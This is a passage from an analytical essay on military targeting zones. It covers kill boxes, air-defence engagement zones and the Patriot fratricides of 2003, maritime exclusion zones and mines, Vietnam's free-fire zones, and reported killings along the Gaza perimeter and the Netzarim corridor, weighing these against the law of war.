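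The battalion commander knew that Company C had reached the bridge, so the required call would probably have prevented the attack. A kill box requires no such call and relies instead on units staying out and on somebody closing it in time. Neither safeguard would protect a unit in Company C's position, out of radio contact and ahead of where everyone expected it. But following the standing order at Nasiriyah might have left Company B without the jets for as long as the radios were down.

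Even with good radios, vehicles can quickly cross the areas that staffs open and close. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle crosses the smallest cell of the present grid, about 8 kilometres wide in southern Iraq, in 12 minutes, and one of the larger keypads of 2003, about 16 kilometres wide, in 24 minutes. Later in the battle, another Marine company drove through Nasiriyah at 43 miles an hour, fast enough to cross the small cell in about 7 minutes. Even at 12 updates a day, the airspace control order changes only once every two hours. In that time, a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour travels 80 kilometres, farther than the length of a full 30-minute cell.

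Welsh describes the same problem in the ground war of 1991. Forward units could advance up to 20 miles in an hour, so a fighter that had taken off an hour earlier might arrive to find American troops in its target area. The scouts, other controllers and the crews of radar aircraft had to keep track of the advance. If it was still unclear where friendly troops were, the fighters could not drop their bombs.

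### Boundaries that never reach the people who need them

For about 15 years, US manuals on kill boxes relied on a computer function that did not exist. Headquarters produced the airspace control order on a system that the air command for the Middle East had adopted in 2001. The officers who wrote the 2005 manual assumed that the services would add kill boxes to that system. The Pentagon agency in charge of the message format created a code, KILLBX, for the format's 2006 version. But the Air Force decided in 2007 to replace the system and did not provide enough money to move the old one beyond the 2004 version, which reflected the doctrine of 2003. The replacement still had not arrived in 2022.

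Fillman and DeFore describe the 2014 and 2018 manuals as "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect". They write that a review begun in 2020 finally revealed that staffs could not put the standard code on an order produced by the old system. Staffs had been using local workarounds to fit new measures into the old format, so two headquarters might have entered the same box differently. The review also found that the services had to agree which type of restricted airspace to use for the upper part of a kill box, because the choice affected how other computers handled it.

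In December 2021 the services tested a common workaround on the computers they actually used. It let staffs send a kill box in the 2004 format, and the main artillery computer responded to it correctly. The old format had the advantage that everyone still used it. The test also confirmed that staffs still had to track each box's status by hand, so a unit could have the correct box on its screen but be mistaken about whether it was open.

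Fillman and DeFore do not link any accident to the missing code. They note that campaigns requiring this sort of attack on an army in the field are intermittent, and that the manuals changed mainly through peacetime tests and exercises. That probably helps to explain why nobody noticed the missing code for so long. For the same reason, the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence of how the system would have performed in a large war.

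The need to track cells by hand weakens RAND's case for replacing a single line with a grid. The nine blocks that held most of the Iraqi army in 1991 would divide into 81 keypads of the type used in 2003, or 324 of the smallest cells in the present grid. Commanders would rarely open all of them separately, but somebody would have to record the status of each one they did open and pass on every change.

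Even when the right order has been sent out, a boundary can fail if soldiers do not know where they are. *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes a cavalry unit that crossed the boundary between two American corps in the 1991 war. Its leaders had not worked out their position. Its rules of engagement forbade it to fire across that boundary, or to fire at all unless someone fired first. The unit mistook American engineers, who were waiting near a group of buildings for a recovery vehicle, for the enemy, and killed one and wounded another. Satellite navigation has since made this mistake easier to avoid, provided that units also have the current boundary.

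### Misjudging what is inside

The unit in the GAO case also failed to recognise American soldiers. Aircrews have made similar errors from much farther away. In 1991 an A-10 killed nine British soldiers and wounded 12 after the pilot mistook them for enemy troops. Their commander, Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Larpent, later blamed "a lack of care by U.S. pilots". On 28 March 2003, five days after the attack at Nasiriyah, another A-10 hit a British armoured vehicle, killing one soldier and wounding four, according to the House of Commons *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. These cases show that crews can badly misidentify vehicles, whatever boundaries are marked on the map.

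Salon puts friendly fire at 24 percent of American casualties in the 1991 war, compared with 2 to 12 percent in earlier wars. Iraqi troops inflicted few casualties on American forces, so each friendly-fire case made up a larger share of the total, and the increase does not necessarily mean that those forces had become more careless. Some veterans thought 24 percent was too low, because commanders had discouraged soldiers from reporting such cases.

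At Nasiriyah, Marines were angry that the pilots had not recognised the distinctive outline of their amphibious vehicles. One pilot had earlier correctly identified white pickup trucks and flatbed trucks. But the jets were at high altitude most of the time, and higher headquarters had forbidden the Marines to put American flags or orange panels on their vehicles. A controller also told the pilots that everything north of the canal was hostile, which gave them a reason to take vehicles there for enemy ones.

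After 1991 the Pentagon promised better technology to prevent friendly fire. It spent $180 million over the next decade without putting a system into service, Salon reports. A reliable device for marking friendly vehicles might have saved the Marines at the canal. It would do much less to protect DeFore's farm vehicle or food truck, because the crew would still have to distinguish unmarked civilian vehicles from unmarked enemy ones. Civilians also have fewer ways to stop an attack once it has begun. Company C had radios, signal flares and a chain of command that could reach the pilots, and stopping the attack still took about a quarter of an hour.

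## Air-defence zones, naval zones and mines

An aircrew over a kill box can often circle while it identifies a vehicle. A crew defending a position against missiles may have a minute, and it sees only a computer-generated symbol on a screen, so armed forces have let machines do part of the target selection in air defence for decades. Navies have done so for even longer with mines. Both practices rely on areas set in advance.

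### Who may fire, and how sure they must be

An engagement zone is a block of airspace in which one kind of weapon is normally assigned to shoot down aircraft and missiles. *JP 3-01*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on air and missile defence, describes three main types. A missile engagement zone is assigned to surface-to-air missiles and a fighter engagement zone to fighter aircraft. In a joint engagement zone, both operate at once. These definitions come from an edition that the Joint Chiefs have since replaced with one dated 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

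Keeping missiles and fighters apart prevents much the same accident as the altitude layers of a purple kill box do. Where a missile zone and a fighter zone overlap on the map, the staff may separate them by height. A naval force's missile zone usually moves with it, centred on the aircraft carrier or other ship the force is protecting.

A joint engagement zone removes this separation. Commanders should use one only when they are confident that they know where every aircraft is and can stop missiles from targeting friendly fighters. They may accept the extra risk to their own pilots when they may need every available weapon against incoming low-flying cruise missiles, or when they have far more sites to defend than forces to defend them.

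The weapons control status is a separate setting with three values:

| Status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only targets identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on the order of a higher authority |

The zone determines who may fire, and the status determines how sure they must be that the target is hostile. Suppose an unidentified aircraft flies into a missile engagement zone and does not answer radio calls. The missile battery is responsible for it, rather than the fighters. Under weapons free, the battery may shoot it down. Under weapons tight, the battery must wait until somebody has identified the aircraft as hostile. Under weapons hold, the battery may fire only if it is ordered to or comes under attack itself.

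Commanders declare a weapons control status for an area and time, and may set different statuses for different weapons. They can make the airspace around important government buildings weapons free while keeping all other airspace at weapons tight or weapons hold. An unidentified aircraft that enters the weapons-free airspace becomes a permitted target, subject to the rules of engagement, even if it does nothing else. An unidentified truck never becomes a permitted target just by being in a kill box, because the crew must still establish that it is a military target.

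Someone must also hold engagement authority, the power to decide on each shot. Commanders may delegate it to different levels for different kinds of target. In the example in *JP 3-01*, a short-range unit may decide to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and a missile battery may decide to fire at ballistic missiles, but normally only the commander of an air-defence sector or someone higher may decide to fire at enemy aircraft. The battery must ask permission for every target under centralized control, while under decentralized control the headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, such as a battery about to fire at a friendly aircraft.

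A battery that loses all contact with its headquarters switches to "autonomous operations", and its commander takes over the decisions under the existing rules. "Autonomous" here means that the unit is operating without its headquarters, regardless of whether a person or a computer in the unit selects the target.

Crews may use procedural identification, which relies on an aircraft's behaviour, such as whether it keeps to an agreed route, instead of identifying the aircraft positively. *JP 3-01* accepts that this brings a higher risk of hitting friendly aircraft, and leaves the choice to the commander. In a large raid, when a single missile that gets through might carry a chemical warhead, the commander may choose to take that risk.

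No status removes the right of self-defence. Under weapons free or weapons tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally fire at it, even if the missile is friendly. So even when a commander chooses the most restrictive status, a crew may still fire at whatever it believes is a missile coming towards it.

### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based missile-defence system, and Aegis defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, calls both "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". He means that once somebody has activated them, they can select and engage targets on their own while operators watch and can override them. Both entered service in the 1980s with automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle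 one target at a time. Operators can quickly return either system to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

In a Patriot battery, the radar tracks an object and the computer compares its flight with stored criteria for aircraft and for different kinds of missile. The resulting classification appears as an icon on the operators' screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. The battery can also send the object a coded radio signal, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to approve the launch, while in automatic mode the computer launches unless an operator stops it.

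Aegis crews prepare more of the decision beforehand. Paul Scharre, who once worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes the process in *Army of None* (2018). Before a mission, the crew programs rules, known as doctrine, for which kinds of track the ship's weapons should respond to and how. Depending on the mode, sailors either approve each launch or stand by to stop the system, which can fire at any track that fits the doctrine. The captain is in a similar position to a commander who opens a kill box for attacks on military trucks, except that a computer determines which targets fit the description.

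Human operators can fail even when the machine works. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported an aircraft descending towards them, and the captain decided to fire. Work blames cognitive overload, since the ship was also dealing with Iranian gunboats, and argues that better automatic handling of the data might have prevented the attack. The case supports him on this point, because the ship had the correct information and people under pressure misread it.

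### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about one minute to decide. They interrogated the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired in self-defence.

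The only check that the battery's crew could make in that minute was IFF, for which coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's system. The board counted their absence as a contributory factor, although the codes might not have helped if the transponder had lost power altogether.

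The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Decisions other people had made long before the engagement narrowed the crew's choice. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The staff who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, so the Tornado flew into danger even though it followed the published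 speeds and heights.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. But they could not have known this, and a crew that waits when the anti-radiation missile is real may not survive. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

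Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

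The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that they were tracking a real missile. They took agreement for confirmation, although the two batteries used the same type of radar and software and could easily have made the same mistake for the same reason. The air controller at Nasiriyah had done the same when he checked twice with a company commander who knew no more than he did. Central Command's summary did not explain why both batteries had made the mistake.

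Accounts of the last step differ. According to The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In *Army of None*, Scharre reports that the centre told the battery only to ready its launchers, and that the missiles launched because the system was in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the crew removed the last human decision before the launch by taking what they thought was a preparatory step.

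The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But the theatre had about 60 batteries, and coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

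These numbers leave very little room for error. Suppose that Patriot's software recognised every enemy missile and wrongly classified only one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would then produce nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on the crews' screens would be friendly aircraft:

41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4.1 false alarms, and 4.1 ÷ (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31 percent

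The calculation is simplified, because several batteries could see the same aircraft and each could make a mistake. It still shows why a crew with good equipment should doubt a symbol when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, even though it would be right to trust that symbol during a heavy missile attack. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures, and the operators' training to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the war the operators were fighting.

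It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's main actions, with new software, displays and training. It also called for better information sharing between air-defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly" in the war after doing badly in many exercises. The board members were puzzled that nobody had already fixed it.

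Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot crews could not tell aircraft from missiles, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. He points out that the coalition "ruled the skies", so any aircraft was almost certainly friendly.

He is right about the odds, but the Patriot batteries in Iraq already had no mission to shoot down aircraft. One shot down the Tornado under the exception for self-defence against missiles, which a stricter weapons control status would have left open. Commanders could have closed that exception only by forbidding crews to defend themselves against a missile symbol or by making the symbol more reliable. The British board's narrower criteria would have made the symbol more reliable with little loss of protection, because Iraq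 did not have the missiles they excluded.

### Exclusion zones at sea

Staffs publish kill boxes and engagement zones to their own side, but a government announces a maritime exclusion zone to everyone, to warn enemy and neutral ships that they may be attacked if they enter. The announcement can protect civilians, because a merchant captain who hears it can stay away. It can also tempt a navy to treat every ship that ignores it as an enemy.

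Britain declared two such zones during the Falklands War of 1982. From 12 April, British forces would treat Argentine warships and naval auxiliaries within 200 nautical miles of the islands as hostile. On 30 April the government replaced this zone with a total exclusion zone, which also covered civilian ships and aircraft. Any vessel there without permission from London would be treated as supporting the Argentine occupation and could be attacked. A circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles covers about 430,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iraq.

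On 2 May the British submarine HMS Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people. An enemy warship is a lawful target anywhere on the high seas, and on 23 April Britain had warned Argentina that it might attack forces that threatened its own, without limiting the warning to the zone. The zone had nevertheless led people to expect that ships outside it were safe, and many took the Belgrano's position as proof that the attack was wrongful. Civilian ships could not rely on being outside a zone either. On 8 June, Argentine aircraft bombed the Hercules, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, in open ocean outside the zones that the two sides had declared.

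During the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988, both governments declared war zones in the Gulf. Iraqi pilots attacked tankers trading with Iran, often by firing Exocet missiles at large radar contacts without identifying them by sight. An Exocet switches on its own radar near the end of its flight and homes in on a ship it detects. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocets, killing 37 sailors. Iraq maintained that the frigate had been inside the war zone, and the United States denied it, but the ship's location could not show whether the pilot had identified it.

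The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law of war at sea by a group of naval and legal experts, covers this practice. It is not a treaty, but navies and governments use it widely. Under its rules, a belligerent cannot escape its duties under the law of war by establishing a zone, and the same law applies inside the zone and outside it. A government that declares a zone must announce the zone's position, extent, duration and restrictions, and keep all of these within what military necessity strictly requires. It must also have due regard for the rights of neutral states and, where necessary, provide safe passage.

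On this view, a ship's presence in the zone can be evidence of what it is doing, particularly if its captain has heard a warning and ignored it. The attacker must still decide whether the ship is a lawful target. Some governments have claimed much the same power over people who stay in forbidden areas on land, though leaving those areas is often harder than changing a ship's course.

### Mines

Whoever lays a naval mine decides almost nothing except where to put it. The classic type is an explosive charge in a steel case, held below the surface by a cable. It explodes when a ship's hull breaks one of the horns on the case. Its position is fixed as long as the cable holds, and its target profile is anything that hits a horn hard enough. Later mines respond to a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. These can be set to ignore small boats, but a large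 ferry and a warship may produce similar signals.

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. The Chinese delegation told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that they had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them after the war. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which is still the only treaty devoted to naval mines. It imposes these main duties:

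- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.
- States may not lay contact mines off enemy coasts and ports with the sole aim of intercepting commercial shipping.
- States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time.
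- If nobody is watching the mines any longer, the state must announce the danger areas to shipowners and governments as soon as military needs permit.
- After the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines.

Under the treaty, states may thus announce a boundary instead of keeping a person on watch. The treaty also has large gaps. It covers only contact mines, and a state can nearly always claim a second aim besides stopping trade or argue that military needs do not yet permit an announcement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice nevertheless held that the United States had broken customary law by laying mines in and near Nicaraguan harbours without any warning, so the duty to notify is broader than the treaty's wording.

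The *San Remo Manual* updates the rules for more modern weapons. States must record where they lay mines, and must give notice when they arm them unless the mines can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives. States can therefore keep the area secret if the target profile is selective enough. A merchant captain unaware of the minefield then depends entirely on the judgement of the people who wrote the profile.

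The American CAPTOR, or encapsulated torpedo, comes closest to that exception. The US Navy introduced it in 1979 for use against Soviet submarines. Work describes a mine anchored in deep water, with a sonar that listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. Once activated, it would detect a hostile submarine and release a torpedo to home in on it without further human action. Work classes it as a "static search" weapon, to distinguish it from loitering munitions and other weapons that travel through an area looking for targets.

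A mine of this kind can attack targets well away from its anchor position. A contact mine threatens a ship only if the ship hits it, so it closes a strip about as wide as the ship, perhaps 20 metres. A torpedo mine that can detect and reach a submarine 1,000 metres away in any direction closes a strip two kilometres wide. Ten such mines in a row could cover a strait 20 kilometres across, which would take about a thousand contact mines. The danger area also extends beyond the row, because the torpedo may chase its target. A notice that gave only the anchor positions would therefore understate the danger.

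Work thinks the risk of CAPTOR hitting the wrong target was extremely low because there were no civilian objects under the sea, the mine responded only to a particular acoustic signature, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. The first reason is the strongest because it depends almost entirely on the place rather than the mine, although research submersibles are an exception. The other two resemble safeguards that failed in Kuwait and at Nasiriyah. A signature can be too broad, as Patriot's missile criteria were, and a crew can miss a message about a boundary.

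### What people still decide after activation

The practices can be ranked by how much a person still decides once the zone is in force or the weapon is active, from most to least.

| Practice | Decision left to a person | What somebody fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter in an engagement zone, or warship enforcing an exclusion zone | Whether each target is lawful and whether to attack it | Area, period, rules of engagement |
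| Patriot or Aegis with approval for each launch | Whether to accept the computer's classification and fire | The same, plus the criteria for classifying tracks |
| Patriot or Aegis in an automatic mode | Whether to stop a launch | The same, plus the choice to launch without approval |
| CAPTOR | Nothing about the individual target | Position and acoustic signature |
| Contact mine | Nothing about the individual target | Position and depth |

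The weapons in the last two rows leave people equally little to do, but CAPTOR's designers made it distinguish submarines from other vessels, which a contact mine cannot do. The difference between the second and third rows may also be smaller than it looks. People approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, but they had only a minute to decide, based on a symbol and the lack of a transponder reply.

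The order does not measure the danger to civilians. An unattended CAPTOR in deep water would probably endanger fewer of them than an attentive Aegis crew beside an airline route, because almost no civilians travel where CAPTOR can reach. On a road used by farm trucks and buses, a commander could not rely on the location to keep civilians safe and would have to depend far more on the target profile.

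## Zones in which people are presumed to be enemies

Suppose a military staff draws a rectangle around a valley road and sends it to aircrews. The rectangle may mean that crews can attack military trucks there without first calling the commander responsible for it. For the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a kill box means only this. The rectangle may instead mean that anyone on the road is probably an enemy, because the army has told everyone else to leave. Or it may mean that the commander wants to wreck the road itself, whether or not anyone is on it.

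When the boundary only waives the need for coordination, a crew still has to find out whether a truck belongs to the enemy. When the boundary serves as evidence of hostility, the crew has to check little more than whether the truck is inside it. When the ground itself is the target, the crew doesn't have to find a truck before firing.

Location is often fair evidence of hostile intent. A man crawling towards a guard post at night deserves more suspicion than the same man in a market, and navies reason similarly about ships that ignore an exclusion zone. But soldiers who rely on location may stop looking for other evidence.

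### Vietnam's free-fire zones

In the Vietnam War, American forces normally needed approval from a South Vietnamese official, usually the province chief, before they bombed or shelled a place. On paper, a free-fire zone was an area where the province chief had approved fire in advance, so gunners and pilots did not have to ask again. The US command later renamed these areas "specified strike zones" because the old name suggested that troops could shoot at anything. The rules still required troops to fire only at the enemy.

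The written rules were already looser than those for a kill box. Strikes in the zones did not need approval from the province chief, who could, in principle, refuse a strike to protect the people of the province. A 1965 directive also told staffs to leave populated areas out of the zones, except those in accepted Viet Cong (communist guerrilla) bases, so villagers there lost that protection because of where they lived.

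Elsewhere, troops emptied an area before it became a free-fire zone. In Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, they removed about 6,000 people from the Iron Triangle, a guerrilla stronghold north of Saigon. Bernard Rogers, a general who took part, later wrote the US Army's history of the operation. He recalled flying over the area two days after it ended and seeing many people who appeared to be Viet Cong, riding bicycles or walking about. They may well have been guerrillas, but a villager who had come back for buried rice would have looked the same from a helicopter.

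Soldiers in the Song Ve valley treated the free-fire zone as permission to kill. The Toledo Blade reported in 2003 that the US Army had moved most of the valley's people to a camp in 1967, and that some farmers had stayed or returned. Tiger Force, an American reconnaissance platoon, fired on about ten unarmed farmers in a field and killed several. The officer in charge later defended the shooting by saying the valley was a free-fire zone.

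Officers could also base this presumption on the time of day. Before the massacre at My Lai in March 1968, officers told their troops that civilians would have left for market by seven in the morning, so anyone still in the village would be an enemy or a sympathiser. The soldiers killed several hundred people. The false presumption removed a reason to hesitate at the start, but it does not explain all of the killing, because the dead included infants, whom nobody could have taken for guerrillas.

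These cases do not show how often troops in the zones ignored the rules, and nobody kept figures that would. Body counts cannot show it either, because a unit that takes everyone in a zone for an enemy will also count the people it kills there as enemies.

### The law on areas and the people inside them

In 1977, two years after the war ended, a diplomatic conference adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which covers international armed conflicts. Five of its provisions bear directly on zones:

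- Article 50(1) defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or to certain other armed groups. In case of doubt, an attacker must consider a person a civilian.
- Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks. These are attacks that nobody aims at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at one, and attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.
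- Article 51(5)(a) adds a particular kind of area bombardment to that ban. An attacker may not treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town, a village or a similar concentration of civilians as a single target.
- Article 52(2) limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.
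- Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to minimise harm to civilians, must cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the expected harm excessive, and must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

Commanders may still waive coordination among their own forces. A kill box may lawfully cover a town with a fuel depot at each end, and a crew may attack each depot if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Bombing the whole town to be sure of hitting both depots would violate Article 51(5)(a). That provision does not apply in empty desert, but the crew must still aim at something specific. Gunners in Vietnam often directed unobserved fire into free-fire zones to harass anyone who might be moving there. Under the later rule, they would need a specific objective,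 such as a track junction that the enemy is using.

An area of land can be a military objective because Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I lists location among the ways an object can contribute to military action. The usual examples are a mountain pass, a river crossing or a hill that overlooks a road. Several states, including Britain, Canada and Germany, confirmed this reading when they joined the Protocol. Capturing, destroying or neutralizing the land must offer a definite military advantage at the time, so an army can't declare a whole district an objective just because the enemy might use it someday. Civilians in an area that qualifies remain civilians, and the attacker must count them when weighing the expected harm against the military advantage.

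Being in a zone does not change a person's status either. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who enters a forbidden strip to report troop positions to a mortar crew may be taking a direct part, but one who enters to pick olives is not, even if both have ignored the same order.

Civilians who stay in a zone after a warning to leave are still protected from attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires warnings in order to protect civilians, and its last paragraph rules out reading any part of the article as permission to attack them. People may stay because they are ill, have no transport or think the road is more dangerous than the house. After a warning, an attacker may expect to find fewer civilians but still has to look for those who stayed.

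An Israeli captain testified about the 2014 war in Gaza to Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans that collects soldiers' testimony and campaigns against the occupation. He said that his battalion commander, when asked about the rules of engagement, had replied that the army had dropped leaflets, so anyone who remained was "in effect sentencing themselves to death". Human Rights Watch (2015) cited this testimony and concluded that Israeli forces had often treated people who stayed behind as legitimate targets, though it accepted that the warnings had saved lives.

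The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it. India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either, while Russia and Ukraine are. The United States and Israel accept that customary law requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate attacks and take precautions, but they have not accepted every article of the Protocol as customary law.

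The rule on doubt is the most contested. The US Defense Department long denied that customary law required it, but in July 2023 revised its law of war manual to say that attackers must presume people to be civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that when there is doubt, careful verification is needed before an attack. Britain, which is bound by the Protocol, stated when it joined that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Soldiers may therefore act on a reasonable belief before they are certain, but the fact that someone crossed a boundary does not by itself resolve the doubt.

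### The perimeter and the Netzarim corridor

Israel restricted movement along the Gaza side of its border fence long before the present war. In *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff*, a case about the army's rules for opening fire there, the Israeli government described the restricted area as unpopulated and especially dangerous to its soldiers and citizens. Between 2005 and 2013, a Palestinian rights group asked the army to open criminal investigations into about two dozen incidents in which people had been killed or injured near the land perimeter. Human Rights Watch reports that, according to the group, the army opened none. The UN human rights office reported that the army closed cases on the grounds that the victim had broken the access restrictions or that the shooting had complied with the rules of engagement. On the first of these grounds, the army could close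 a case without asking who the victim was, because the person had crossed the boundary.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army widened this strip from about 300 metres to between 800 and 1,500 metres. Breaking the Silence's *The Perimeter* (2025) puts the new zone at 55 to 58 square kilometres, which is about 16 percent of Gaza and includes about 35 percent of Gaza's farmland. Soldiers told the group that they had divided the area into polygons and demolished nearly everything in each. The army demolished many buildings in the perimeter because of their location, whereas elsewhere in Gaza it usually "incriminated" a building first, meaning it found that the enemy was using the building.

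Here the army treated the whole area as something to destroy. According to The Jerusalem Post, a sergeant-major told the group that at least a few dozen of the houses his unit demolished held clear evidence of militant use, including hostages' belongings, but that the unit had demolished hundreds. The army replied that the security zone was vital to prevent another attack like that of 7 October and that all its actions complied with international law. Under the law, military operations must have required the destruction of each building. A clear field of view has military value, but the convenience of a flat strip a kilometre wide does not show that every house in it had to be destroyed. Amnesty International called for an investigation into wanton destruction and collective punishment, both of which are war crimes.

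Soldiers also said that crossing the boundary was treated as evidence that a person was an enemy. A sergeant who served in northern Gaza in August 2024 told Breaking the Silence that the orders were "Adult, male — kill", and that troops were to fire near women and children to drive them away. He did not know whether anyone had told Palestinians about the line, which was not marked on the ground. A captain in the armoured corps recalled no clear rules of engagement. The captain said that anyone who crossed the line was considered a threat, and that company and battalion commanders could decide the details.

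The harshest accounts come from the Netzarim corridor, a strip about seven kilometres wide that the army cleared across the middle of Gaza. Kubovich (2024) collected them for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in *‘No Civilians–Everyone’s a Terrorist’*. A senior officer told him that the division commander had designated a "kill zone" where troops shot anyone who entered. The zone's boundary was not marked on any map. Another officer said it reached "as far as a sniper can see", and a third soldier recalled it moving by 500 metres from one day to the next. By contrast, military staff publish the coordinates and times of a kill box so that everyone concerned can check them.

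Soldiers described shooting a boy of about 16 who turned out to be a civilian. When somebody pointed out that the boy had been unarmed, the battalion commander replied that anyone who crossed the line was a terrorist. On another occasion, a deputy battalion commander ordered troops to shoot two people who were walking with raised hands and a white flag. The two people turned back. An officer said the army had announced 200 dead militants but confirmed only ten of them as known Hamas operatives. The other 190 were not necessarily all civilians, but the army announced them as militants without knowing that they all were.

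Officers also described a way to get around the air force's initial refusal to strike unconfirmed targets. A "flash procedure", meant for troops under fire or evacuating casualties, guaranteed an air strike within 30 minutes without further approval. According to one officer, the division commander told subordinates to use it when the air force refused a target. In that case, the coordination they bypassed had been protecting civilians as well as friendly troops.

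The army denied the statements attributed to the division commander. It said that senior commanders had approved its plans and orders, that it struck only military objectives, and that it investigated suspected violations. Dawn's *Haaretz accuses troops of indiscriminately killing Palestinians* called the response a firm rejection.

The witnesses are anonymous, and Breaking the Silence has a political aim. Their accounts differ over women and children, although that fits the captain's description of local commanders setting their own rules. The Guardian's *Israel military razed Gaza perimeter land to create ‘kill zone’, soldiers say* reports that its journalists interviewed four of the soldiers, who corroborated the accounts. In July 2025 another soldier told Sky News that his unit had orders to kill everyone who entered its area, even "a teenager riding his bicycle", according to Consortium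 News' *Another IDF Soldier in Gaza Speaks Out* (2025). So many similar accounts make it likely that some units fired on people because of where those people were. They do not establish that there was an army-wide order. The army denies giving one, and some of the soldiers did not describe one.

The army had reasons to want distance around its positions. A deputy brigade commander explained in The Times of Israel's *In Gaza’s Netzarim Corridor, IDF establishes temporary bases for an indefinite stay* that troops need enough space to respond before an attacker reaches them. Many Palestinian fighters also do not wear uniforms. The sergeant who described the perimeter thought only someone ready to risk death would walk into it.

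Even if fighters are far likelier than civilians to enter such a strip, most of those who enter may be civilians. Suppose 1,000 people live nearby, 20 of them fighters, and that on a given day one fighter in ten crosses the line but only one civilian in a hundred. Two fighters and about ten civilians cross, so the chance that any one of them is a fighter is:

2 ÷ (2 + 9.8) ≈ 17 percent

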